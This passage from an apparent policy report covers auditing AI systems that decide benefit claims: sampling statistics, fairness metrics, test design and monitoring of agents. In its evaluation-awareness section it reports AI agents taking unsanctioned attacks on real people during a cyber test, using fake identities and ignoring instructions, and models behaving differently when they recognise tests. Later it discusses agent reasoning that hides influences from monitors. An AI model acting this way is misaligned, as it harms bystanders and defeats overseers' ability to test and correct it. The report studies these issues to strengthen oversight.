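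GSA and industry disagreed about how far down the supply chain the duties should extend. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explained that the June draft would have bound developers, operators, integrators and service providers, even those outside the main contract. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called this unworkable for companies that publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Nvidia argued that obligations should follow the data, "not the model's authorship". GSA largely accepted this, and the final clause extends only to subcontractors that handle government data.

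That rule is sensible for protecting data, but under it a developer that published its weights and never handled a claim would not have to explain to the example agency how it trained the model. Auditors would have white-box access but might not have the training data. They would have both for a model that is "fully open" under the clause, meaning that its developer has published the data and code as well as the weights.

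Agencies have to settle several other matters for themselves:

- **Retention.** If the vendor must delete everything at once to protect privacy, the contract should first have it deliver the log to the agency.
- **Portability.** Instructions, logs and stored outputs should reach the agency in a format it can read without the vendor's software. Zava would secure export rights at signing.
- **Third parties.** GSA's clause lets hosting, support and similar providers see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A vendor could cite this limit to refuse an outside auditor, unless the contract names auditors as permitted readers.
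- **Trade secrets.** The contract can let a vendor keep details out of the published report while still requiring it to show them to the auditor.

GSA's clause covers only products with a large language model, so it would not apply to a risk score like Rotterdam's. It also generally does not cover AI that contractors use only internally, and contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing contracts.

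Zick and colleagues describe similar gaps in other governments' rules. One city used AI to analyse camera footage of parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood, but the contract was too small to trigger a full review. Elsewhere, a welfare office bought a case-management product without considering that AI would decide the order in which caseworkers saw claims. Systems that an agency builds itself never go through procurement. An agency could close most of these gaps by applying audit terms whenever it uses AI in decisions about people, whatever the price or type of contract.

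### Secrecy, theft and cost

Vendors have real reasons to limit access. Cen and colleagues note that companies fear losing their competitive advantage if information leaks, even when they share it only with an auditor, and they consider the training procedure the most likely of the items an auditor might request to expose trade secrets. Theft of the weights would be worse, since a thief could run the model without paying to develop it.

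But most white-box audits don't require the weights to leave the vendor's premises. An auditor can work in a secure room on a machine with no outside connection, and staff can check whatever the auditor takes out. If the auditor could take out 10 megabytes of notes and results a day, removing the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would take almost 550 years.

Structured access is an alternative in which the vendor runs approved tools on the model and returns only the results. The agent in AuditBench worked in a similar way, receiving the output of the white-box tools but not the weights. Some methods would cost the vendor more. A natural language autoencoder, for example, requires training two copies of the model under examination. Smaller vendors may not be able to afford this, and PSC had already asked GSA to reduce the clause's compliance burdens.

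Black-box testing carries some risk too. Cen and colleagues point out that someone with unlimited queries could, in theory, reconstruct a model, so they suggest capping the number. A reasonable cap would still allow an audit. Running 2,000 old claims in two versions, ten times each, takes 40,000 queries, which is 4 percent of the number of claims the example agency's system handles in a year.

If a vendor will not admit the agency's chosen auditor, the two could agree on an intermediary, such as a national audit institution or a specialist laboratory. The intermediary would examine the model under a duty of confidentiality and publish its conclusions without the confidential information behind them. Readers would have to trust the intermediary, so it should at least disclose what access it had and which tests it ran.

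Under any of these arrangements, the vendor could show the auditor a different model from the one that decided the claims. The agency can have the vendor commit to a hash of the weights when a version goes into service, and the auditor can check the weights against that hash inside the secure room. The auditor can also rerun a few hundred logged claims and compare the new answers with the originals. Small differences may come from rounding or random sampling, but a large shift in the refusal rate would need an explanation.

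## Testing for errors, unequal treatment and rare failures

Even auditors with full access cannot examine all one million claims that the example agency decides each year. They have to test a sample and work out how far the results apply to the rest. The arithmetic is the same for a coded rule and a large model, but its assumptions are harder to satisfy as systems become more capable.

### How many claims to check

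Suppose the auditors expect the agency's system to make wrong recommendations about 5 percent of the time. They want to measure the rate to within one percentage point, at 95 percent confidence. The number of randomly chosen claims they need is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²,

where p is the expected error rate, m is the margin and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.05 and m = 0.01, n comes to about 1,825. Halving the margin would take four times as many claims, about 7,300.

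If an expert needs an hour to decide each claim from scratch, 1,825 claims take a little over one person-year, which an agency of this size can staff. But if experts wrongly fault 2 percent of the sound recommendations, the measured error rate rises by almost two points, twice the margin the auditors were aiming for. A second expert should therefore review every claim where the first disagrees with the system, and some where they agree.

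An overall error rate also does not show how many errors are wrongful refusals and how many are wrongful approvals. Suppose the system recommends refusing 200,000 of the million claims, and all 50,000 errors are among them. The error rate is still 5 percent, but a quarter of the recommended refusals are wrong. Auditors should sample refusals and approvals separately.

Small groups need the same treatment. If 2 percent of claimants apply through an interpreter, a random sample of 1,825 claims will contain only about 36 of theirs. If the system's true error rate for them is 10 percent, twice the rate for everyone else, the auditors still have a 29 percent chance of finding two errors or fewer among the 36 and concluding that nothing is unusual.

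Auditors can solve this with a stratified sample, drawing a set number of claims from each group. With 1,825 claims from each, they could measure the gap between error rates of 5 and 10 percent to within about 1.7 points. To get the overall error rate, they must weight each group's rate by its share of all claims. A plain average of the two rates would give 7.5 percent, when the true figure is 5.1 percent.

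Checking many groups creates false alarms. If auditors compare 20 groups that the system treats alike, and each comparison has a 5 percent chance of showing a gap by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. Auditors should name the groups in advance and recheck any gap on a fresh set of claims.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the agency also uses a model to flag claims for fraud investigation. One percent of claims are fraudulent. The model catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, which sounds respectable. Over a year it produces these results:

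| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8,000 of the 57,500 flagged claims are fraudulent, or about 14 percent. This share is the model's precision. It is low because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the honest ones produces more flags than the fraud does.

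A vendor could truthfully describe this model as 95 percent accurate, since it classifies 948,500 claims correctly, but a model that never flagged anyone would be 99 percent accurate. Auditors should therefore ask for the catch rate, the false-flag rate and the precision, and should be suspicious of a single accuracy figure when the model is meant to detect something rare.

Catching more fraud would barely help the people wrongly flagged. If the model caught all the fraud, its precision would rise only to 17 percent. If it instead cut false flags from 5 percent of honest claims to 1 percent, precision would rise to 45 percent. Low precision does less damage when a flag leads to a request for a payslip than when it stops the payment, so the criterion should depend on what the agency does after a flag.

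Missed fraud is harder to measure because fraud is rare among unflagged claims. About one in 470 is fraudulent, so a random sample of 1,825 would contain roughly four cases. An agency that investigates only flagged claims cannot calculate what share of all fraud it catches, because it doesn't know how much is in the claims it never checked.

### Equal in what respect?

Auditors who want to know whether the model treats two groups equally could compare its error rates or its precision. Generally it cannot be equal on both. Precision depends on how common fraud is in the group:

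precision = c × b / (c × b + f × (1 − b)),

where b is the share of claims that are fraudulent, c is the catch rate and f is the false-flag rate. Suppose the model has the same error rates for both groups, catching 80 percent of fraud and wrongly flagging 5 percent of honest claims. If 1 percent of claims in group A are fraudulent and 3 percent in group B, the model's precision is 14 percent for A and 33 percent for B. An investigator who opens a flagged file from group A is much more likely to be troubling an honest person.

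The agency could raise precision for group A to 33 percent and still catch 80 percent of the group's fraud if it had a model that flagged only about 1.6 percent of honest people in that group. Honest people in group B would then be three times as likely to be flagged as those in group A. With equal error rates, precision can be the same for both groups only if fraud is equally common in both or the model never flags an honest person, and neither is likely.

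The dispute over COMPAS, a score used in the United States to predict reoffending, was largely about how to measure fairness. Journalists compared how often it wrongly flagged Black and white defendants as likely to reoffend, while the vendor argued that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both comparisons were legitimate. Verma and colleagues list the lack of standardised metrics among the obstacles to AI audits. Without a standard metric, an agency can choose whichever measure makes its system look best.

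Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues offer a different choice in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), between equal performance across groups and a minimum level of performance for every group. Sometimes fairness should mean equal performance, as in sorting job applications. In other settings, such as medical diagnosis, the minimum matters more. A minimum has one clear advantage for benefit claims. An agency could achieve equality by making more mistakes about the group it currently serves best, but it could not meet a minimum that way.

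For recommended refusals, a sensible criterion would be to set the same maximum rate of wrong refusals for every group and require an explanation for any large gap between groups, even when all are below the maximum. For fraud flags, the best main measure is probably the false-flag rate among honest claimants, because they are the people a false flag harms. The report should still include precision.

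Auditors who use these measures still need to change one trait in a case and run it again. That test shows whether the system responds to the trait itself, while group comparisons show what happens to people who have it. Changing a student's migration background would not have changed the result of DUO's student-grant algorithm, but a group comparison would have revealed a disparity.

### Benchmarks made for other work

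Few published benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method, resemble a government agency's work closely enough to replace tests of its own. Rystrøm and colleagues drew on public administration research to determine what a benchmark for AI agents in government would need. It should be process-based, with later tasks depending on earlier ones, as in a real case. Its tasks and data should be realistic, and the tasks should be ones that public bodies perform or that face the same requirements. Its results should cover cost and fairness as well as success.

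A review of more than 1,300 papers against these criteria found no benchmark that met them all. Only 1.9 percent of the papers reported fairness and 20.7 percent reported cost. One paper reported both, and 77.6 percent reported neither. Only eight process-based benchmarks were specific to the public sector, in fields such as court administration, climate finance and logistics.

An AI model did most of the labelling, and the researchers labelled 54 papers by hand to check it. They defend the main finding on the ground that the model generally applied labels more readily than they did. That was true of process-based benchmarks, where agreement was poor, but the model found fewer public-sector benchmarks than the researchers did, so it may have missed some. The model and the researchers agreed well on cost and fairness, and only one paper in the whole collection reported both, so the labelling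 is unlikely to have missed a benchmark that met every criterion.

The process criterion matters most for agents. Rystrøm and colleagues note that research on earlier failures, including the Dutch childcare-benefits affair and Michigan's automated unemployment system, often finds that too much attention went to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it. A benchmark that gives the model a complete file and tests only its decision could not reveal that an agent sometimes fetches the wrong person's earnings.

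An agency can still use general benchmarks to reject models. A model that cannot follow a prescribed format in a general test will probably not manage it in a benefits office either. A high score, however, is much weaker evidence that a model is ready to handle claims.

### Testing on the agency's own past cases

The example agency already has better test material in its archive. Its old claims include badly scanned medical reports, missing payslips and contradictory dates, in roughly the same proportions as future claims will. Before launch, the agency can run a new system on several thousand old claims without affecting anybody, and see what each one costs to process. Nevada tested its appeals tool this way.

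Past decisions are a poor standard for testing a system because they can include officials' mistakes. Suppose officials got 10 percent of past claims wrong. A system that decided every claim correctly would agree with them only 90 percent of the time, while one that reproduced all their mistakes would agree every time. An agency that chose the system with the higher agreement rate would buy the worse one. If the officials had been harsher towards one group, that system would be too, and its harsher decisions would count as correct in the test.

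Fraud records are also incomplete, because an agency knows the outcome only of claims it investigated. Suppose two groups of 100,000 claimants each have 1,000 fraudulent claims. If officials investigated a random 10% of one group and 1% of the other, they would find about 100 cases in the first and 10 in the second, so fraud would look ten times as common in the first group. A model trained on those records would learn to rate that group as higher risk, and a test on the same records would make those ratings look accurate.

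Appeals correct some old errors, but only for claimants who appealed, and people who are ill or struggle with official letters may be the least likely to do so. The rules may have changed since the original decision. A general-purpose model may also have seen published appeal rulings during training and could give the right answer from memory. Testing on recent, unpublished claims reduces that risk.

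Auditors can avoid much of this by having experts decide a random sample of old claims again, without seeing the original decision or the system's recommendation. The agency can only learn what fraud the flags miss by investigating some claims at random, including ones not flagged as suspicious. These checks impose on honest people, so they should be as light as possible.

### What a clean test can rule out

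Sampling works well for errors that happen in one case out of twenty. Some failures are much rarer and much worse, such as an agent sending one claimant's medical file to another claimant. Auditors may run thousands of tests without seeing a failure of this kind.

If a failure has probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence. For small p, the answer is close to

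p = 3 / n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, the agency needs 30,000 clean trials. Even then, a rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100 failures a year at a million claims. The sample of 1,825 claims that measured ordinary errors so well would, if clean, leave room for about 1,640 serious failures a year. Ruling out more than one a year would take three million clean trials, which is three years of the agency's work.

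If the system fails once during the test, the auditors can continue, but they need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to support the same limit. They must count that failure even if the developer has fixed it. If the fix changes the system, they are testing a new one and should start the count again.

Doing 30,000 expert reviews at an hour each would take 18 person-years. Software can check for some failures with much less work, for instance by comparing the name on every outgoing letter with the name on the file. Auditors can therefore set a tight upper limit on how often a failure occurs if they can define it exactly. In practice, the limit will stay loose for failures they can't define exactly, such as a misleading summary of a medical report.

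The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the auditors write 300 test claims and run each 100 times, for a total of 30,000 trials. If the failure depends on something in the claim, they have had only 300 different chances to trigger it, and the limit is nearer one in 100 than one in 10,000.

The tests must also resemble the conditions in which the agent will be used. A random sample of old claims represents ordinary claimants, but not people who plant text in documents to manipulate the agent. These people look for weak points, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to how often they will succeed. Past claims also don't test how the agent applies next year's benefit rules.

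Targeted tests can reveal more than random ones when auditors have some idea where failures are likely. Suppose they suspect that the agent confuses claimants who share a name with someone else in the earnings database, and that one claim in 1,000 comes from such a claimant. A random set of 30,000 trials would include only about 30 of these claims. If the auditors instead test 3,000 of them and find no failures, the failure rate for that kind of claim is at most about one in 1,000. The agency handles 1,000 such claims a year, so it should expect no more than about one failure a year from this cause, though the test doesn't cover causes the auditors didn't think of.

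### Systems that recognise a test

All of this arithmetic assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Rotterdam's fraud model could not do otherwise, but a large model may detect that it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and behave differently. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) named evaluation awareness as an important limitation in separate tests of whether models sabotage their work, because it can make results unreliable.

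An incident at the same institute is evidence of how much this matters. In July 2026 its staff were testing how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

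Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). That rate is not a sound estimate for an office agent, because the testers had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible within the agent's limits. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

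In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examined why the model had behaved this way. Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated, so it might simply have been mistaken. For the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. They stopped the run just before the attack, added evidence to the agent's notes that the maintainer was a real and uninvolved person, and let the run continue.

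The added evidence did not lower the attack rate. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every observed run, although when asked separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Most of the other models in this experiment also attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do harm. An auditor who asks the example agency's agent whether it would ever send a refusal without approval should therefore give the answer little weight and test what the agent does.

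Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted to deliver an attack in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the later Anthropic models in 1 percent or fewer. The later Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of its runs. The researchers therefore cannot tell how much of the fall between Anthropic's models came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

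Recognition can also distort results in the other direction, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent may overstate what it would do on a live system. The institute still recommends treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 had called real people simulated. That seems right for auditors too, since an agent that wrongly decides a claimant is fictional could harm that person.

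These experiments covered only cybersecurity tasks, and the researchers relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning. Nobody knows how often an agent that processes benefit claims would recognise a test, or whether it would then change its behaviour. The trend is discouraging, however. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models scored about the same on most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mowshowitz considers the similar scores a setback because he expects such tests to become more misleading. His view is partly a forecast, but similar scores are weaker evidence of similar behaviour if the newer model recognises more of the tests.

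Test recognition can greatly raise the limit that the rule of three gives. Suppose an agent recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials then carry information about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, which is 1,000 failures a year at the example agency. If the agent recognises every test, the trials put no limit on its failures in use. The auditors would not know how many tests the agent had recognised, although white-box tools can sometimes reveal recognition that does not appear in a model's output.

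More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous with an agent. An agent that can send real email or make real payments during a test may do damage, as the July incident showed. But confining it to a copy of the agency's systems gives it more chances to notice that the setting isn't real. UK AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. A benefits agency should use a closed copy despite the loss of realism, and fill it with real past claims, as far as privacy law allows, to make it more convincing.

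The agency can then compare the test results with live work. If experts find errors in 2 percent of 1,825 test claims and 5 percent of 1,825 live ones, the three-point gap is well outside the margin of error of about 1.2 points. Either the test claims were easier than real ones or the agent behaved differently in the test, and in both cases the test result was too favourable. This comparison works only for common errors. A live sample of that size has about a 17 percent chance of including a failure of a kind that occurs once in 10,000 claims, so the agency can find most such failures only by monitoring the agent's work as it happens.

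## Overseeing agents while they work

An agency could test a fixed model such as Rotterdam's before launch, approve it and examine it again a year later, because little would change in between. The example agency's claims agent, however, chooses its own steps for each claim. If it takes 200 steps per claim and handles a million claims a year, it takes 200 million steps between yearly reviews. Some of those steps depend on other departments, such as the tax authority that holds earnings records, and these departments can change their data or systems without asking whoever approved the agent.

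The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), which includes officials from several governments, wrote in *Governing with agentic AI* that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

### Approval by event

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, looked at the arrangements that agencies already have. They drew five requirements for governing agents from earlier research:

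- Distributed implementation: the units that share an agent agree on who is responsible for which part.
- Visibility: the agency keeps an index of its agents and monitors their activity in real time.
- Evaluation: before launch, the agency tests the whole system on its own tasks and compares it with how staff do the work.
- Security: departments work together to protect the agent against manipulation and data theft.
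- Auditing: independent examiners check that the other arrangements meet proper standards.

They then interviewed six officials from six German agencies, three of them federal, two state and one municipal. In these agencies, separate units handle data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and can veto a project. Project teams consult these units when something happens, such as when a project starts using a new kind of data or moves from prototype to wider use. Once a unit has approved a project, officials generally don't treat governance as a continuing task. Some teams reduced a project's scope before these units saw it, which interviewees called "self-censorship". Only one official mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority.

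Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents intensify three problems these agencies already have. Oversight must be continuous, because reviews triggered by individual events cannot keep up with a system that generates events all day. The people overseeing an agent need to understand both the technology and the benefit rules, but few do. Departments also have to coordinate, because when an agent works across several of them, nobody may be responsible for the result. The researchers would keep some central coordination and move much of the daily supervision to the departments whose work the agent does. That makes sense, but their interviewees described staff in those departments as overworked and lacking digital skills.

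The study interviewed only six officials, all volunteers from an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, and the interviews dealt largely with existing digital projects. The interviews are good evidence of how approval works in these agencies but weaker evidence of what would go wrong with an AI agent.

### The staffing sum

The simplest form of continuous oversight is to have a person check everything. The alternative is a monitor, which is software, often another AI model, that reads an AI system's activity and flags suspect cases. At 1,600 working hours a year, the example agency would need these numbers of reviewers:

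| Method | Hours a year | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes on every claim | 167,000 | 104 |
| All 200 steps of every claim, at 15 seconds a step | 833,000 | 521 |
| All 200 steps, but only for the 2 percent of claims that a monitor flags | 16,700 | 10 |

The monitor cuts the reviewers' work by 98 percent, but nobody reads the claims it doesn't flag. Suppose the agent mishandles 1,000 of the million claims and the monitor flags 90 percent of those. Reviewers never see the other 100, and they have to read 19,100 correctly handled claims to find the 900 mishandled ones, or about 21 for each.

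The plan leaves little spare review capacity. If a software update raised the share of flagged claims from 2 to 3 percent, ten reviewers would leave almost 11,000 flagged claims unread each year. The agency could make the monitor less sensitive so that its staff could keep up, but the monitor would then miss more faults.

Flags may save more work when errors are common. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated checking American food-benefit cases before payment. Under the main assumptions, reviewing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags that point to a specific discrepancy. The advantage persisted across a wide range of assumptions, but the results still depend on them. The simulation assumed that the AI would flag 80 percent of the errors visible in a file, that 80 percent of flags would be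 right, and that reviewers would take five minutes per flag and correct 80 percent of the correctly flagged errors. At those rates, reviewers would correct only 64 percent of the visible errors, and the AI could not flag income from a job that the applicant never disclosed. At the example agency, by contrast, only 4.5 percent of flags would be right, because serious agent failures are much rarer than payment errors.

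The ten-minute figure for a basic check is realistic. Chohlas-Wood cites one state where experienced caseworkers took less than five minutes to check only a household's income and about seven and a half minutes to do a broader review.

Many agencies lack the resources for even that. Rudolf Rojas, the US Agriculture Department official who called a human in the loop "untenable", wants agents to do the work and then report back. Will reports that Rojas would first require a sound risk-management framework and an analysis of the agency's networks. Ajay Phogat, the customs official who disagreed, compared using AI to giving a child a gun, and said whoever does so is still responsible for the consequences.

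Rojas has a point about cost, but his safeguards are mostly for security. An agency that monitors the network could notice an agent sending files to an unknown server, but not a refusal based on the wrong woman's earnings, because that refusal produces the same traffic as a correct one.

### How well people catch AI errors

The staffing calculation assumes that reviewers notice faults. The most encouraging evidence that they do comes from Colorado's unemployment-benefits agency. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight adjudicators write follow-up questions to claimants and employers, with and without an AI draft. The adjudicators left the draft unedited only 22 percent of the time and almost never discarded it. The agency's quality reviewers, who did not know how each version had been produced, preferred the edited drafts to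 the unedited ones. But careful review used up the time the drafts were supposed to save, and the average saving of four seconds was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The agency's leaders had chosen the eight adjudicators, who were fairly experienced and had no backlog. Their task was also to improve drafts, and improvement is easier to measure than whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

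Child-welfare workers can be even less deferential. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers disregarded middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and rarely changed a decision to match the score. They often explained that the tool relied too much on past events and lacked context. This shows independence, but a worker who ignores most scores will also ignore some that are right.

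Other professionals have done worse when the AI was wrong. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food benefits but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult questions about the rules without looking anything up. Most also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set between 53 and 100 percent. On average, the suggestions raised scores from 49 to 70 percent. On questions where the researchers tested wrong suggestions, caseworkers got 38 percent right unaided, and a wrong suggestion lowered their score by 18 percentage points. On the easier questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two thirds.

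The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the accuracy they perceived and the chatbot's actual accuracy was only 0.04. They also rejected good advice, and scored only 65 percent on hard questions even when every suggestion was correct.

Whether an error is too harsh or too lenient may also affect how well reviewers correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with each answer already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade that was three points out of ten too harsh or too lenient. When the proposal was too harsh, teachers' own grades were 22 percent further from the correct one if it was labelled as coming from AI rather than a colleague. When it was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. If benefits reviewers behave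 the same way, wrongful refusals will survive review more often than wrongful approvals, but nobody has tested this on claims.

These results make sense together if reviewers do well when they can form their own view and badly when they depend on the AI for the facts. Reviewers depend on the AI in this way when it summarises a file for them. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarises asylum interviews for British caseworkers. The Home Office told Parliament in a written answer that specialists had checked every summary before the pilot and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Even so, 23 percent of users were not fully confident in the remaining summaries.

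The tool went into full use in April 2026, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* by the campaign group Open Rights Group. That month a member of Parliament asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister, Norris (2026), replied in *Asylum* that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim, citing the "Human in the Loop" principle. But caseworkers can still decide a claim wrongly because a summary left something out, and without the specialists' check they would have to reread the transcript to notice the omission. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls a similar appeal to caseworkers' discretion, in a public register of algorithms, a "comforting but shaky reassurance".

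Reviewers do better when they can see the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) used a simulated court to test an AI tool that checked debt cases and cited the passages in the file behind each recommendation. With the tool, reviewers' accuracy rose by 6 percent and their time fell by more than a quarter. The example agency could have its agent do the same, so that a reviewer looking at a recommendation based on earnings can open the earnings record and see the name on it.

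Some faults are invisible to any individual reviewer. In an experiment reported by EU Policy Lab (2025), human-resources and banking professionals were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from a fair one. Even with excellent reviewers, an agency needs to compare groups to find discrimination.

Overseers may also lose skill over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from research on automation that long use of AI erodes the abilities overseers need. This is a position paper and does not measure the decline, but guarding against it would take little extra work. Reviewers could decide some claims from scratch without seeing the agent's recommendation, which would keep them in practice and give auditors decisions to compare with the agent's.

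An agency should also measure how attentive its reviewers are. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that records alone cannot show whether a human override was substantive or just a formality. The agency could test its reviewers by putting files with known faults into their queue and blocking any letter that results. If they catch 80 percent, the example agency would correct 720 of the 1,000 faulty claims and 280 would get through, compared with 100 if reviewers caught every fault they saw.

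### The working parts

*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the American research institute Data & Society, argues that people can oversee agents only if the builders design the means to do it. For the example agency, the first step is to give each agent its own identity. If the claims agent logs in with a caseworker's account, the earnings database records the caseworker's name against every search. If the agent has its own account, listed in the agency's index beside a responsible official, investigators can trace what it did and the agency can suspend it without locking anyone else out. When it asks another department's agent for data, the request should include that identity and the claim number, so that investigators can match the entries in both departments' logs.

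The agent's account should have narrow permissions. For example, it could let the agent look up earnings only by the claimant's official number, let it draft a refusal but not send it, and block it from changing bank details. The first limit would have prevented the search by name that mixed up two women's earnings. Permissions are more dependable than a monitor here because they block an action whether or not anyone recognises it as a mistake. But they can't prevent errors in work the agent is allowed to do, such as misreading a medical report.

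For those errors the agency needs live logs, which a monitor can read while the claim is still open, and alerts that reach somebody who can act. Schmitz and colleagues found that agencies usually separate technical staff from staff who know the subject, and they recommend building oversight tools for each group. Alerts could follow the same division:

| What the monitor finds | Who receives the alert | What they can do at once |
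|---|---|---|
| A recommendation that contradicts a document in the file | A senior caseworker | Hold the letter and correct the claim |
| Repeated attempts to open files the agent has no right to see | The security team | Suspend the agent's account |
| A sudden rise in refusals | The official responsible for the service | Stop all refusals |

The agent's account should not be able to close an alert. A copy of each alert, with the response and the time of the response, should go to a record kept outside the team that runs the agent, so that auditors can see which alerts staff ignored. The software should hold a flagged letter until a person clears it, because an alert is too late once the letter is in the post. At 20,000 flags a year, about 55 claims a day would wait for a reviewer, and nearly all of them would be sound.

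The agency must also review claims that the monitor did not flag. One reviewer can check all the steps of about 1,900 such claims a year. A random sample of that size would probably contain none of the 100 faulty claims that the monitor misses. But if the monitor cannot detect an error that affects 1 percent of claims, the sample will contain about 19 examples, even if nobody thought to look for that error.

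Somebody must have the authority to stop the agent. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) defines a human operator as a trained person with enough authority to override the system. It also warns against what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where the nearest person takes the blame when the system fails. A caseworker who has no authority to stop the agent should not be held responsible for its faults.

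Santoro also proposes automatic pauses when results fall outside an expected range. Suppose one recommendation in five is normally a refusal. With about 2,700 claims a day, chance alone would usually move the daily refusal rate by less than a percentage point. If the limit were 23 percent, chance would almost never trigger a pause, while a fault that added 110 wrongful refusals a day would usually trigger one on the first day. Real claims vary more than this, for example after a factory closes, so the agency would have to base the limit on its own past data.

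The agency could pause only the agent's refusals and let its approvals continue. But if the agent would refuse 200,000 claims a year and experts need an hour to decide each one, the agency would need 125 full-time staff to decide them without the agent. An agency that has already let those staff go will be reluctant to stop the agent.

### Using AI to check AI

A monitor that reads 200 million steps a year almost has to be software. *AI auditing AI*, a Route Fifty commentary, supports using AI to audit AI because of its speed, scale and consistency, but offers no measurements. It also lists the main objections: the two systems may share blind spots, officials may trust the result too much, and somebody must audit the auditing system.

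The 90 percent catch rate in the staffing calculation may be optimistic. Suppose the monitor only matched the best AI reader of altered logs in the test by Dai and colleagues, catching 49 percent of the faulty claims and wrongly flagging 5 percent of the sound ones. Spotting a falsified log is a different task from spotting a faulty claim, and better monitors may exist, but at those rates the example agency's monitor would flag about 50,000 claims a year. The full check would then take 26 reviewers, and the monitor would still miss 510 of the 1,000 faulty claims.

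This calculation treats every fault as equally likely to be caught, so it understates how many get through when the agent and the monitor share blind spots. Suppose half of the 1,000 faults come from misreading one type of medical report, and the monitor uses the same model and misreads it too. It catches none of those 500 and 90 percent of the rest, so 550 faults get through. Tests with planted faults would reveal this only if someone had thought to plant that kind of fault. Using a different model should help, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

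Buying the agent and the monitor from one vendor adds a conflict of interest, since each correct flag is evidence against the vendor's own agent. The vendor might also update both at once, and if flags then fell by half, the agency could not tell whether the agent had improved or the monitor had become less sensitive. A monitor from another company, or at least a version that the agency can keep fixed while the agent changes, would let the agency tell the difference.

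What the monitor reads matters as much as who made it. Many monitors read the agent's written reasoning, which is convenient because it is in plain language. But Young's tests showed that this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. If an old note suspecting fraud influenced the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the monitor will find nothing wrong. A capable model might also learn to avoid whatever its monitor looks for.

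The monitor should therefore compare the agent's reasoning with what the agent did, using records that the agent cannot write to. A few lines of code can make some of these comparisons without AI. For example, the code can hold the letter if the reasoning cites the claimant's earnings but the database's log shows a search for someone else.

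## What public auditors have examined and found

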